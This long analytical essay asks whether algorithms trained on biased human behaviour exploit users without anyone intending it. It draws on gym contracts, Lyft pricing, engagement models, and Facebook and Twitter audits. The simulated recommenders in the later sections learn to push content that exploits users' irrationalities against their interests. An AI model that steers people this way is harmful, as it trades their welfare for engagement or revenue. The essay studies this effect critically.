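# Whether algorithms optimised on biased human behaviour exploit people without anyone intending it

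## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Many companies now use software to decide what customers see, what they pay and which offers they get. Online shops use it to rank products, ride-hailing firms to set fares, and video services to pick the next video. The software learns from records of what people clicked, bought, watched or turned down, then favours whatever raises a number the company tracks, such as revenue or viewing time. Psychologists and economists have for decades documented situations in which people predictably choose badly by their own standards, and sellers can profit from such mistakes. Software that searches for revenue might therefore come to rely on customers' mistakes even if no engineer ever thought about them.

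Software that adapts to people could exploit them in some cases without being bad in general. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) grant that personalisation benefits consumers in many ways, and say the harm arises when consumers lack information or have behavioural biases. We need evidence to tell how much of this harm there is and whether anyone has to intend it, and that evidence is easy to misread without a few definitions.

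### Predictable mistakes

A behavioural bias is a systematic tendency to choose in ways that serve the chooser's own aims badly. Because a bias pushes choices in the same direction each time, a seller's revenue can come to depend on it. Occasional slips, such as misreading a menu, vary in direction and mostly cancel out over many customers.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, define a mistake as ε = D − D*, where D is the choice a person actually makes and D* is the choice the same person would make after thinking carefully with all the information available at the time. The standard is the person's own considered view, not an expert's, so D* can differ between two people in the same situation. Someone who watches videos all evening has made no mistake if they would choose to do the same on reflection.

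Present bias is the tendency to give the present too much weight relative to the future. It makes a workout less attractive tonight than it seemed when planned a week ago, and people who don't foresee this about themselves buy the wrong gym contract. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 came 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. They could have saved about $600 each over the whole membership.

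People also tend to stick with defaults, meaning whatever happens if they do nothing. When an employer replaces "tick this box to join the retirement plan" with "tick this box to stay out", savings rise. Automatically renewing subscriptions rely on the same tendency, which *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) measures by looking at what happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card. The customer usually has to give each subscription service the new details, and so has to decide whether to go on paying. For all ten services in the study, cancellations jumped in the month of replacement. Taking the initial subscribers as given, the study estimates that inertia raises sellers' revenue by 87% on average if its cause is inattention, and by 120% if its cause is the effort of cancelling. The study cannot separate the two causes, which matters because a person who knows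 about the charge and decides that cancelling is not worth the effort may not be making a mistake.

A third bias is that shoppers treat $4.99 as much cheaper than $5.00 because its first digit is lower. Strulov-Shlain's *More than a Penny's Worth* used sales records for 3,500 products at 25 American chains and found that shoppers respond to a one-cent rise from a price ending in 99 as if it were a rise of more than 20 cents. *Left-Digit Bias at Lyft* (List, Muir and colleagues, 2023) models the perceived price as the dollars plus (1 − θ) times the cents, where θ measures inattention. It estimates θ at about 0.5 for passengers of Lyft, an American ride-hailing company. A passenger with that θ perceives $13.99 as roughly $13.50 but perceives $14.00 accurately, so the one-cent difference feels like about 50 cents.

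### From choices to a policy

Behaviour data are records of what people did, such as clicks, purchases, viewing time, accepted fares and ratings. The objective is the measured quantity that a system maximises. The policy is the rule the system ends up with for deciding what to show, offer or charge each person. A policy may be a short formula or a large model that nobody can read line by line, but in either case one can ask what it does.

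The process that links them is a loop. It begins when the company logs people's choices, which its engineers use to train a model to predict what a given person will do when faced with a given item or price. According to *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023), the systems that rank social media posts share this foundation, though the details differ between companies. They use past interactions to predict future ones and order the feed by those predictions. The feed code that the social network X published in 2026 is a current example. According to the trade news site PPC Land, it uses a person's history to estimate the probability of 15 actions, including liking, replying, lingering on a post and blocking its author, and combines these probabilities into one weighted score.

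The next step is selection. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions to randomly chosen users and keeps the one that scores better on the objective. Large platforms run these tests all the time. The winning version goes live, and people's responses to it enter the log as new behaviour data. From then on, the log records how people respond to what the current policy shows them, rather than how they behave in general.

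The loop doesn't need a record of why anyone clicked. The usual workaround is to assume revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) finds this assumption throughout the way platforms model their users. Ludwig and colleagues point out that, in the notation above, a standard recommender system is built on the assumption that ε averages zero for a given person and situation. A behavioural bias is a case where that average is not zero.

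### Two meanings of "biased data"

In most writing about algorithms, "biased data" means records that misrepresent a population or carry past discrimination. For example, Amazon trained a hiring algorithm on its own past hiring decisions, and the algorithm reproduced their gender bias. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues discuss this case in *Human bias in algorithm design*, but they focus on how an accurate, complete and representative log of behaviour can still consist of choices that the people who made them would call mistakes.

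Their savings example shows the difference. Suppose one group of workers saves through automatic deductions from future pay rises and another through deductions from present pay. The first group will tend to save more. An algorithm trained on the first group's records would infer that people like to save, while one trained on the second group's would infer that they don't. Both sets of records are accurate, and more data would not help, although it often does when a sample is unrepresentative.

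The Amazon case also differs from exploitation of a bias in who is harmed. Amazon's recruiters made the skewed choices and the applicants were harmed by them, whereas exploiting a bias harms the person who makes the mistake.

The two meanings overlap. Kleinberg et al. report an audit of Facebook's main feed, which found that in the United States it ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it ranked posts by friends of another religion lower. When the auditors asked users for their stated preferences (what people say they want, as opposed to what they click), users valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. Quick, automatic choices, accurately recorded, therefore seem to have been enough to produce a discriminatory ranking.

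### Exploitation of a bias

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them. Philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair, but a narrower and more measurable notion is enough for this question. Exploitation of a bias is an outcome in which the company that runs the system (the operator) gains because the user errs, and the user is worse off than without the error, regardless of anyone's motives.

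Exploitation requires both that a person is made worse off through a bias and that someone else gains from it. Kleinberg et al. imagine a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. The owner, who finishes any bag of crisps within reach, used to buy only a few small ones. The pantry detects how fast they run out and orders bigger bags, then more of them. Its maker sells appliances, not crisps, and wants owners to be happy in the long run so that they will recommend the product. The owner is worse off because of a bias, though nobody intended it. But the maker gains nothing from the overeating and may well lose a recommendation, so this is harm without exploitation. If the maker were instead a grocer who earned a margin on each bag, the same software would make this a case of exploitation.

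Profiting from someone's need is different from exploiting a bias. The philosopher John Locke considered the captain of a ship in distress who has to pay 5,000 pounds for an anchor that normally sells for 100. Locke thought the price unjust, and many people would agree. But with the ship at stake, the captain is right to pay, and an hour of calm reflection would not change that. Similarly, a driver who takes a poorly paid job because the rent is due is not making a mistake, while a driver who takes it because they habitually underestimate fuel costs is. Both acceptances look the same in the log, which is one reason why evidence of low pay or high prices cannot settle whether a system exploits a bias. Plain ignorance also differs from bias, because a buyer who had no way of learning about a defect has not reasoned badly.

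The comparison is with how the same person would fare if the product still existed but they didn't make the error. A gym member who wasted $600 may still be glad to have joined. A service can therefore exploit a bias and still do its users good on the whole, so its popularity doesn't show that it isn't exploiting them.

### Three claims and what would support them

The suggestion that algorithms exploit people without anyone intending it contains three separate claims:

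1. The optimiser finds the bias: the policy comes to depend on a mistake that people make.
2. The user ends up worse off than without the mistake.
3. Nobody meant it: the people who built and ran the system did not aim at profiting from the mistake.

Showing that an optimiser has found a bias requires evidence about the policy itself. This could include prices that bunch just below round numbers, different treatment of people who are prone to an error and people who are not, or offers that change when researchers remove the error from the data. Showing only that the bias exists and that using it would increase the system's measured reward establishes an incentive, which is a feature of the training set-up by which some behaviour raises that reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, stress that a system can have an incentive and never act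 on it, for instance because it has too little data or because training settles on a different solution.

Revenue and viewing time rise both when customers are happier and when they make more mistakes, so the algorithm's objective can't show whether users are worse off. Showing that requires an estimate of D*. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users extra information and suggestions, because people whose choices were already well considered should be less likely to change them. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes another approach, based on a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The researchers offered some participants an optional tool for setting daily time limits on their own apps. Of those offered the tool, 89% used it, and the group's social media use fell by 16%. Participants were also willing to pay $4.20 on average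 to keep the tool for three weeks, which is hard to explain if they were content with their own behaviour. From this and a second intervention, the researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day.

Even so, the estimated loss is modest, at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. The study compares this with estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. The dollar loss rests on simplifying assumptions, and the participants were volunteers who answered advertisements on Facebook. But the study is right to measure the cost of the error rather than the value of the product.

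Whether anyone intended the exploitation depends on what the designers knew and wanted. The evidence for that is in design documents, records of experiments, internal messages and testimony, not in measurements of users' behaviour. (Whether a system could have intentions of its own is a separate dispute.) It is hard to prove that nobody intended an effect, and an accidental effect can become intentional if an analyst notices what a policy is doing and the company keeps it. Allcott and colleagues note that a March 2026 decision in K.G.M. v. Meta held Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. The figure of 31% is equally consistent with deliberate and accidental design.

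Lyft's fares show that sophisticated pricing software can fail to exploit a large bias in a company's data. In 2019 passengers accepted 50.1% of offers at $10.99 and 48.7% at $11.00, and List and colleagues found a similar drop at every dollar. Yet Lyft was as likely to offer a ride at $14.00 as at $13.99. Its pricing model assumed that demand falls smoothly as prices rise, which kept prices stable but hid these drops. Staff had already tried 99-cent endings in a handful of cities, because other firms used them, and had detected no significant effect on ridership or profit. List and colleagues calculated that this trial had been too small to detect one. They then ran an experiment with 21 million users, in which the most profitable version raised profit per user by 0.39%. They estimate that full use of 99-cent endings could bring in about $160 million a year, if the effects last.

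People found this bias, not the optimiser, and any use of it after that was deliberate. The typical change in the experiment made passengers' rides a few cents cheaper, though a full 99-cent policy would raise many fares. List and colleagues consider the effect on passengers' welfare unclear. If most other things people buy already have prices ending in 99 cents, passengers may have been taking too few Lyft rides before.

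## How mistaken choices are recorded as preferences

A platform can harm its users while trying only to please them, because it infers what they want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* examines this with a small mathematical model. The model's platform aims only to improve its users' welfare, so advertisers and profits can't explain the harm. But it can observe only how long people stay, not how much they benefit, so it optimises for session length.

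### A user with two selves

The model splits each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which weighs the visit against other uses of the time. The user goes through items (posts or videos, say) one at a time. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
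- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the same time.
- q, the "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- p, the "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

A visit has two phases. At first the reflective self is interested and gains v − W per item on average. Its interest survives each item with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that the reflective self has had enough, but it can only leave when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. The user goes through another p/(1 − p) items on average, gets nothing from them and loses W on each. Adding the two phases gives:

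Expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it takes its own weakness into account. If expected utility is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. With p = 0, the user looks at 5 items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a utility of 2.5. If the platform moves to content with p = 0.5 and nothing else changes, sessions grow to 6 items but utility falls to 1.5, because the user would rather have skipped the extra item. Near p = 0.714, sessions reach 7.5 items and utility reaches zero, and beyond that point the user quits. The platform sees engagement rise steadily and then collapse without warning, much as when a heavy user suddenly deletes their account.

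This result doesn't depend much on the numbers chosen. When only moreishness varies, the value of p that maximises session length always leaves the user with a utility of zero. Users are then no better off than if they had stayed away, even if the platform sincerely wants to help them.

As with the "smart" pantry, this is exploitation only if the platform gains from the extra items, for example by showing an advert after each one.

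### What session length can't show

If p were always zero, session length would often be a good guide to utility. Raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 and v from 1.5 to 1.6, for example, would lengthen the session from 5 items to 10 and raise the user's utility from 2.5 to 6. A platform that ran an A/B test and kept the version with longer sessions would then keep the better version. But by the same rule, it would also keep the version with longer sessions in cases where that version leaves users worse off. The table applies the two formulas to several changes a platform might make, with W = 1 throughout.

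| Content | Expected session length | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point (v = 1.5, q = 0.8, p = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds interest for longer (q = 0.833) | 6 | 3.0 |
| More compulsive (p = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| More compulsive and more valuable (p = 0.5, v = 1.9) | 6 | 3.5 |
| Slower to deliver (v = 1.2, q = 0.9) | 10 | 2.0 |

Three of these changes each lengthen the average session from 5 items to 6, but they leave the user with a utility of 3.0, 1.5 or 3.5. A platform that records only session length cannot determine which utility resulted.

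The row in which content becomes both more compulsive and more valuable is probably the most realistic, since videos that are hard to stop watching are often good. If each item's value rises by 0.8 times p, utility climbs from 2.5 to 3.5 as p goes from zero to 0.5. It then falls, reaching zero at about p = 0.86, where sessions average nearly 11 items. A team guided by session length would raise users' utility at first and then lower it, while session length increased throughout.

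The user in the last row has no impulsive self. They stay twice as long and gain less because the content takes longer to give them what they came for, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, describe an experiment that found something similar on a real system, where some people clicked more because they were struggling to find the information they wanted. These users are doing the best they can with a bad service rather than making a mistake.

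Whenever maximising engagement and maximising utility lead to strictly different content, the engagement-maximising content must be more moreish than the utility-maximising content, or have a longer span and a lower value per item, or both. Only moreishness involves a behavioural bias, so a gap between engagement and welfare doesn't by itself show that an optimiser has found one. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

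The same reasoning applies to screen design. Suppose a video site shows a menu of thumbnails, each with a 10% chance of tempting the impulsive self. With ten thumbnails, the chance of an impulsive click is about 65%. A longer menu also gives the reflective self better options, so some choice is good for the user. Tests that maximise session length will tend to favour menus that are too long, although in the model the user could sometimes be better off with a longer menu than the one chosen.

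Other behaviour data can reduce the ambiguity. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become more moreish. A prompt to take a break gives people who are merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will scroll past it, so many departures straight after a prompt point to a high p. But this inference relies on an assumption about how the prompt affects people, which can't be derived from the log.

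### What happens when people stop

The model's users know their own weaknesses, so although they may get very little from a platform, they never visit when they expect to lose by it. Real users may be less protected. In their experiment with time limits, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems. Someone who underestimates p will keep visiting after the visits stop being worth it.

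Experiments that pay people to leave a platform offer a rough test. If users only visit when it benefits them, making them stop should not make them happier. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Their well-being rose, and they spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone, but they knew less about the news. After the experiment they used Facebook much less than before and valued it less. The researchers conclude that the usual ways of measuring what Facebook is worth to its users may overstate it.

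A much larger study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), found smaller effects. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. They paid 27% of them $150 to deactivate for six weeks and the rest $25 to deactivate for one week. Relative to the one-week group, the six-week group improved on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. For comparison, the average psychological intervention in a published meta-analysis achieves 0.27. The Instagram result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of outcomes in the study.

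These results are some evidence against the idea that people use Facebook exactly as much as is good for them, but they don't show that it does much harm. Mood is only part of what people want from an app. The larger study also included only people who had agreed to stop for $25 a week, which leaves out those who value the platforms most. Participants spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other phone apps, so the study largely compares these two platforms with their competitors. If the competitors also optimise for engagement, the comparison could miss a loss common to all of them.

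### Why better logs would not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a platform can't tell from behaviour alone which choices are mistakes, however much behaviour it records. They describe a person by a reward function, which assigns a value to every action in every situation, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good sense and biases. An observer sees the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

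Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what the person will do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, because we can choose a planner that produces this behaviour whatever the person's values are.

Three accounts could explain why someone watches videos until two every morning. In the first, which is revealed preference taken literally, the person places a value of 1 on whatever they do and 0 on everything else, and plans perfectly. In the second, they hate everything they do and always choose the option that is worst by their own values. In the third, they value nothing and act by rote. All three accounts fit every click, and more clicks could not rule any of them out.

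Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Here that doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description, and show that all three strange accounts are close to the simplest possible, because a short program can build each of them from the behaviour itself. A sensible account (the person enjoys the first hour and then fails to stop) has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation, and so is probably more complicated. This last step is an argument and not a proof. But they do prove that for any sensible account there is an account of about the same complexity in which the person wants exactly the opposite. (Both results assume a programming language that can express operations such as "reverse all the values" briefly.)

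A system that acts on its guess could lose a lot. If it knows nothing about the true reward function, whatever it does, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

Breaking the tie requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about what people value or what counts as choosing well that doesn't come from observing them. Gorman and Armstrong compare such assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning. Their examples include the assumption that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad, and the assumption that moral values take priority over tastes. They think a complete list would be far too long to write by hand.

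The two-selves model also makes the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Many users seem to agree, at least when they pay for tools that limit their own screen time. But the log contains no evidence against the opposite view, that the impulsive self is the real one.

People judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share many normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of these, together with a lot of data, will be enough to tell mistakes from preferences. A natural candidate is that people's slow, careful choices are closer to what they want than their quick ones. This assumption makes predictions that researchers can check.

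### Quick choices and slow ones

One prediction is that an algorithm will pick up more prejudice from hurried choices than from considered ones. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) first tested this in the laboratory. They asked 981 Americans to choose four films from a set of 42. Each film came with a recommendation from a stranger, whose randomly assigned name suggested a race and a gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The rest had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty.

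Participants picked about 18% of the films recommended by someone outside their group. They picked films recommended by someone in their own group more often, by 1.4 percentage points among unhurried participants and 3.1 points among hurried ones. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on each set of choices. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than the others, compared with about one place higher for the one trained on unhurried choices.

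A second experiment, with 753 white men, had different results. The men favoured their own group by 0.5 points when hurried and 0.8 points when not, neither of which is statistically distinguishable from zero. The algorithms trained on these choices still favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 and 1.9 places respectively. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise, and that sorting by predicted clicks can turn a tiny difference into a gap of several places. A ranking may therefore show a bias that someone inspecting the raw choices would miss. But the experiment does little to support the idea that hurry causes the bias, since the hurried men showed no more favouritism in their choices than the others.

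The Facebook audit mentioned earlier, by the same researchers, compares two algorithms that learn from different kinds of choice. News Feed ranks friends' posts and learns from scrolling and liking. People You May Know suggests new friends and learns from decisions about whom to add. On all nine measures in a survey of 300 users, people reported deliberating more over adding friends.

In the American audit, 662 users shared their screens on a video call and went through the first 60 items in their feeds, rating each post that came from a person from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Research staff noted the apparent race of each poster. Among posts that users rated equally, News Feed ranked those from the user's own racial group 1.19 places higher on average. It even ranked own-group posts in the quarter that users least wanted to see above other groups' posts in the next quarter up.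 For People You May Know, tested with 436 users, the audit detected no difference and could rule out one larger than 0.19 places.

The researchers repeated the audit in India with 200 Hindu and Muslim users and found a gap of 1.11 places in News Feed. For People You May Know, the estimated gap was about 0.2 places, but the sample was too small to rule out a gap of 0.8.

Users' own ratings didn't justify this skew, and a smaller American sample of 104 users suggests that it grows as people engage with their feeds. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts that users said they most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had liked or commented on. If Facebook trains on those likes and comments, it is learning from choices that its ranking has already skewed.

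The evidence that quick choices cause the skew is weaker than the evidence that it exists. The two algorithms differ in many ways besides the speed of the choices behind them, and Agan and colleagues couldn't see how either one works. They also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but how familiar each suggested friend was. Familiarity isn't the same as wanting to be friends, so the null result for People You May Know doesn't quite show that its rankings match what users want.

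*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter that tested more directly whether an engagement-based ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from that of the user's own decisions about whom to follow.

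The tweets the algorithm chose were angrier than those shown in date order, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Users also felt worse about the other side after reading them. On political tweets, the algorithm did worse than date order at giving users what they said they wanted, by 0.18 standard deviations, even though Twitter's internal experiments had found that it makes people spend more time on the platform.

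For tweets of all kinds, however, users preferred the algorithm's selection by 0.06 standard deviations, a small improvement for a system with so much data. The case against engagement ranking is much stronger for some kinds of content than for others, as one would expect if items vary in moreishness and value. The audit also did not measure lasting effects. Milli and colleagues cite a longer experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how users felt about the other political party.

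### Asking people what they want

If clicks misrepresent what users prefer, a platform can ask them directly. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so they can't replace the click log, but a platform can use a small survey to correct it. Agan and colleagues propose that platforms collect both ratings and clicks for a sample of posts, and train a model to predict the gap between the two from features of the user and the content. The platform can then adjust the ranking of every post by its predicted gap, without anyone having to specify in advance which groups or biases to look for.

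They also suggest a method that doesn't need ratings. Letting a video play takes less thought than writing a comment. If people let a certain kind of video play but rarely comment on it, they may be watching automatically, and the platform could extrapolate from that difference to estimate what they would choose with still more thought. This depends on effort being a good sign of endorsement, but someone who spends ten minutes on a furious reply may regret it more than someone who smiles at a photograph and scrolls on, despite having deliberated more.

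Milli and colleagues tested the simplest version of the survey approach. They built each user a new timeline from the ten tweets the user most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so the user had rated. The new timelines contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's own, and more happiness.

Partisanship in the political tweets fell almost entirely because users had rejected tweets from the other side. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking by stated preferences would have shown people more posts from outside their racial or religious group in the Facebook audit, but on Twitter it showed them fewer tweets from outside their political group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference and not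 just a reflex.

If so, the re-ranking worked as intended, because it was meant to give people what they want on reflection, and some people want to hear less from their opponents. One can still object that this is bad for democracy, but that is different from objecting that the platform has misread its users. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without this reduction in tweets from opponents. However, the tie-break adds a goal that users had not expressed.

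The exercise was also limited. Each user had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and Twitter's engagement algorithm had picked about half of them. Civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce among them. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

Stated preferences can also be wrong about the individual. People may say what they think the researcher wants to hear, although this seems unlikely to explain the Facebook result, since none of the 50 participants who were asked guessed that the study was about race. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change people's assessments of their own values. Answering a survey is also behaviour, so treating the answer as the truth requires a normative assumption too. A quick verdict on the twentieth tweet in a row is far from the considered choice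 D* that defines a mistake. A platform that optimises hard for good ratings may also get them in ways that benefit no one.

The wording of the question matters, because a platform that asks people how much of their time on it they regret, and then tries to reduce that number, can make them worse off. In the earlier case where more compulsive content is also more valuable, utility peaks at 3.5, where the user regrets one item in six. Eliminating regret would mean going back to p = 0, where utility is 2.5. Regret also falls to zero when users leave the platform for good, because they no longer spend any time there. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* therefore recommends using regret to find out how moreish the content is, but warns against minimising it.

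There is some evidence that firms prefer clicks for reasons of their own. Netflix held a competition to predict viewers' ratings of DVDs. According to Gorman and Armstrong, it later found that data on what people watched was more useful for its business, and switched to optimising engagement and eventually retention. The change may or may not have served its viewers better.

Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already predict users' survey answers and use those predictions in their rankings, and that this can help to keep users. Rankings still rely mainly on engagement, partly because it is much easier to measure and partly because advertising revenue depends on time spent. Once a company's own surveys show a gap between what people click on and what they want to see, it is harder to call the resulting harm accidental.

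## How trial and error finds biases that nobody named

A company can profit from a mistake without knowing that its customers make it. It only has to try several versions of something and keep whichever earns the most.

Suppose an online shop tests two versions of a product page, each on 100,000 randomly chosen visitors. The plain version gets 4% of its visitors to buy, and the version with a clock counting down to the end of the offer gets 5%. With that many visitors, the difference is far too large to be chance, so the shop adopts the clock.

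The clock could have worked for several reasons. If the offer really ends at midnight, the clock gives people useful information, and some buyers would otherwise have put off the purchase and missed the discount. If the clock restarts for every visitor, it probably hurries people into buying things they would have decided against. Either way, the shop sees 4% and 5% and can make its choice from those two numbers alone.

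The log does not record whether the extra 1,000 buyers regret their purchase. The shop can't use it to identify them either, because most of the 5,000 would have bought from the plain page anyway and their sales look the same. The shop could subtract returned goods from its sales figures, but regretted purchases that people don't return would still count as sales.

Somebody had to think of the clock, and may have known what it would do. But the test would have worked just as well on a version that a designer produced by accident or that software generated at random.

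An A/B test sends half the visitors to the worse version for as long as it runs. Bandit algorithms, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines, send fewer people there by shifting traffic towards whichever version has scored best so far. A simple one sends 90% of visitors to the current leader and splits the other 10% evenly between the two versions, in case the leader is ahead only by luck. Once the clock is ahead, 95% of visitors see it. Over 200,000 visitors, this would bring in about 9,900 sales, compared with 9,000 from an even split. A contextual bandit also uses the circumstances of each visit, so it might end up showing the clock only on phones late at night, even though nobody suggested that tired people are easier to hurry.

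These methods can only find a bias if a person or program tries something that exploits it, and the effect is large enough to stand out from chance. A test with 100,000 visitors per version would usually miss an improvement from 4% to 4.04%, which would take nearly 4 million visitors per version to detect reliably. Lyft's first trial of 99-cent endings failed for this reason. Large platforms can therefore find much weaker biases than small shops.

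### A simulated video recommender

A simulation can include how much each choice is worth to the user, which is missing from the log. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that offers a user one video a day, chosen from 1,000 new ones, and scores a point if the user watches it to the end.

Each video has ten features, which take values between 0 and 1. Five relate to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five to irrationalities, such as the use of cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers, which describe what they enjoy and which tricks work on them. Let dR² be the squared distance between the video and the user on the preference features, and dp² the squared distance on the irrationality features. Then:

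Probability of watching to the end = exp(−dR² − dp²)

Value to the user of watching = 10 − 100 dR²

The user's alternative activities have a value of zero, so a video is worth watching only if dR² is below 0.1. Tricks make the user more likely to watch but add nothing to the video's value.

A recommender is choosing between two videos. The first suits the user's taste (dR² = 0.05), but its tricks mostly don't work on them (dp² = 0.5). The user would watch it with probability 0.58 and gain 5 from doing so. The second suits their taste less well (dR² = 0.2) but has the right tricks (dp² = 0.1). The user would watch it with probability 0.74 and lose 10 from doing so. The recommender picks the second video, which the user is more likely to watch.

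The recommender can learn to do this without any concept of a trick. At the start it has no data on the user, so it generates 1,000 imaginary users at random. It then gives more weight to those whose tastes and weaknesses fit which videos the real user has and hasn't finished, and picks the video that this weighted group is most likely to finish. The procedure treats all ten features alike. Only the formula for the user's value separates preferences from irrationalities, and the recommender never uses that formula.

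Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 users. When a recommender was given all ten of a user's numbers, users watched about 77% of its videos and ended up with an average value of about −2.4. When it always recommended the video closest to the user's preferences, they watched 46%, for an average value of about +3. A recommender that started with no information about users began below 40% watched and moved towards the results of the fully informed one as it learned. Another was given the user's preferences from the start but had to learn their irrationalities, and it did the least harm at first but became worse for users as it collected more data.

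In the formula for watching, a trick that fits the user raises the probability exactly as much as a storyline that fits them. Gorman and Armstrong point out that this is why knowing only irrationalities was as useful for getting videos watched in their results as knowing only preferences. Real viewers may be less susceptible to tricks. If tricks counted for a fifth as much as taste, the user would watch the first of the two videos with probability 0.86 and the second with probability 0.80, so the recommender would pick the better one. If tricks had no effect, it would always choose the video the user liked best.

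The finding that users lose overall also depends on the numbers chosen. A viewing rate of 77% implies that dR² and dp² add up to about 0.26, or about 0.13 each given the symmetry. That puts dR² only slightly past its break-even point of 0.1. If the penalty for a poor match were halved (a value of 10 − 50 dR²), users would gain about 2.7 from the same recommendations instead of losing. They would still gain more, about 3.8, from the recommender that follows their preferences.

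The simulated user also never gives up on the site, whereas the user in the two-selves model quits once visits stop being worthwhile. The recommender considers only today's video, and planning over many days raises separate problems. Gorman and Armstrong acknowledge that a real company would usually care more about keeping its customers than about getting them to finish one video. So whether exploitation survives in practice depends partly on whether it drives customers away, which in turn depends on competition.

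### Whether competition favours tricks

In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999), the legal scholars Hanson and Kysar argued that competition selects manipulative practices whether or not sellers understand them. They were writing mainly about dangerous products. Because people's mistakes are systematic, the way a seller presents a product affects how risky it seems, and the seller earns more if buyers underestimate the risk. A firm that finds such a presentation by chance will grow, and its rivals must match it or lose business. Eventually the surviving firms behave as if they had studied their customers' psychology. Hanson and Kysar think this would happen even with biases that psychologists haven't discovered and sellers can't name.

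One of their examples comes from public health. The psychologists Neil Weinstein and William Klein tried several ways of making people more realistic about their own risks. Showing them a list of the worst risk factors made them more optimistic, because they compared themselves with someone who did everything wrong. Health campaigners who discovered this would presumably drop the list. But a manufacturer that printed a similar list on a risky product, even in good faith, would have little reason to remove it if sales went up.

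Hanson and Kysar admit that psychology can't predict which bias will dominate in a given setting, because biases push in different directions. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to forecast consumer behaviour, but much less of one for a seller, who can try things and see what works.

*Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) updated the argument for companies that hold detailed records on millions of people. Psychologists usually guess at a bias and then design an experiment to test it, and decades of this work have produced a few dozen well-documented biases. A company can instead start with its records, search them for situations in which customers behave in unusual ways that are profitable for the company, and watch for those situations to recur. Calo calls this the "mass production of bias". In one imaginary case, a company finds that people pay more for silver jewellery after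 a power cut, and it can use this without knowing why it happens.

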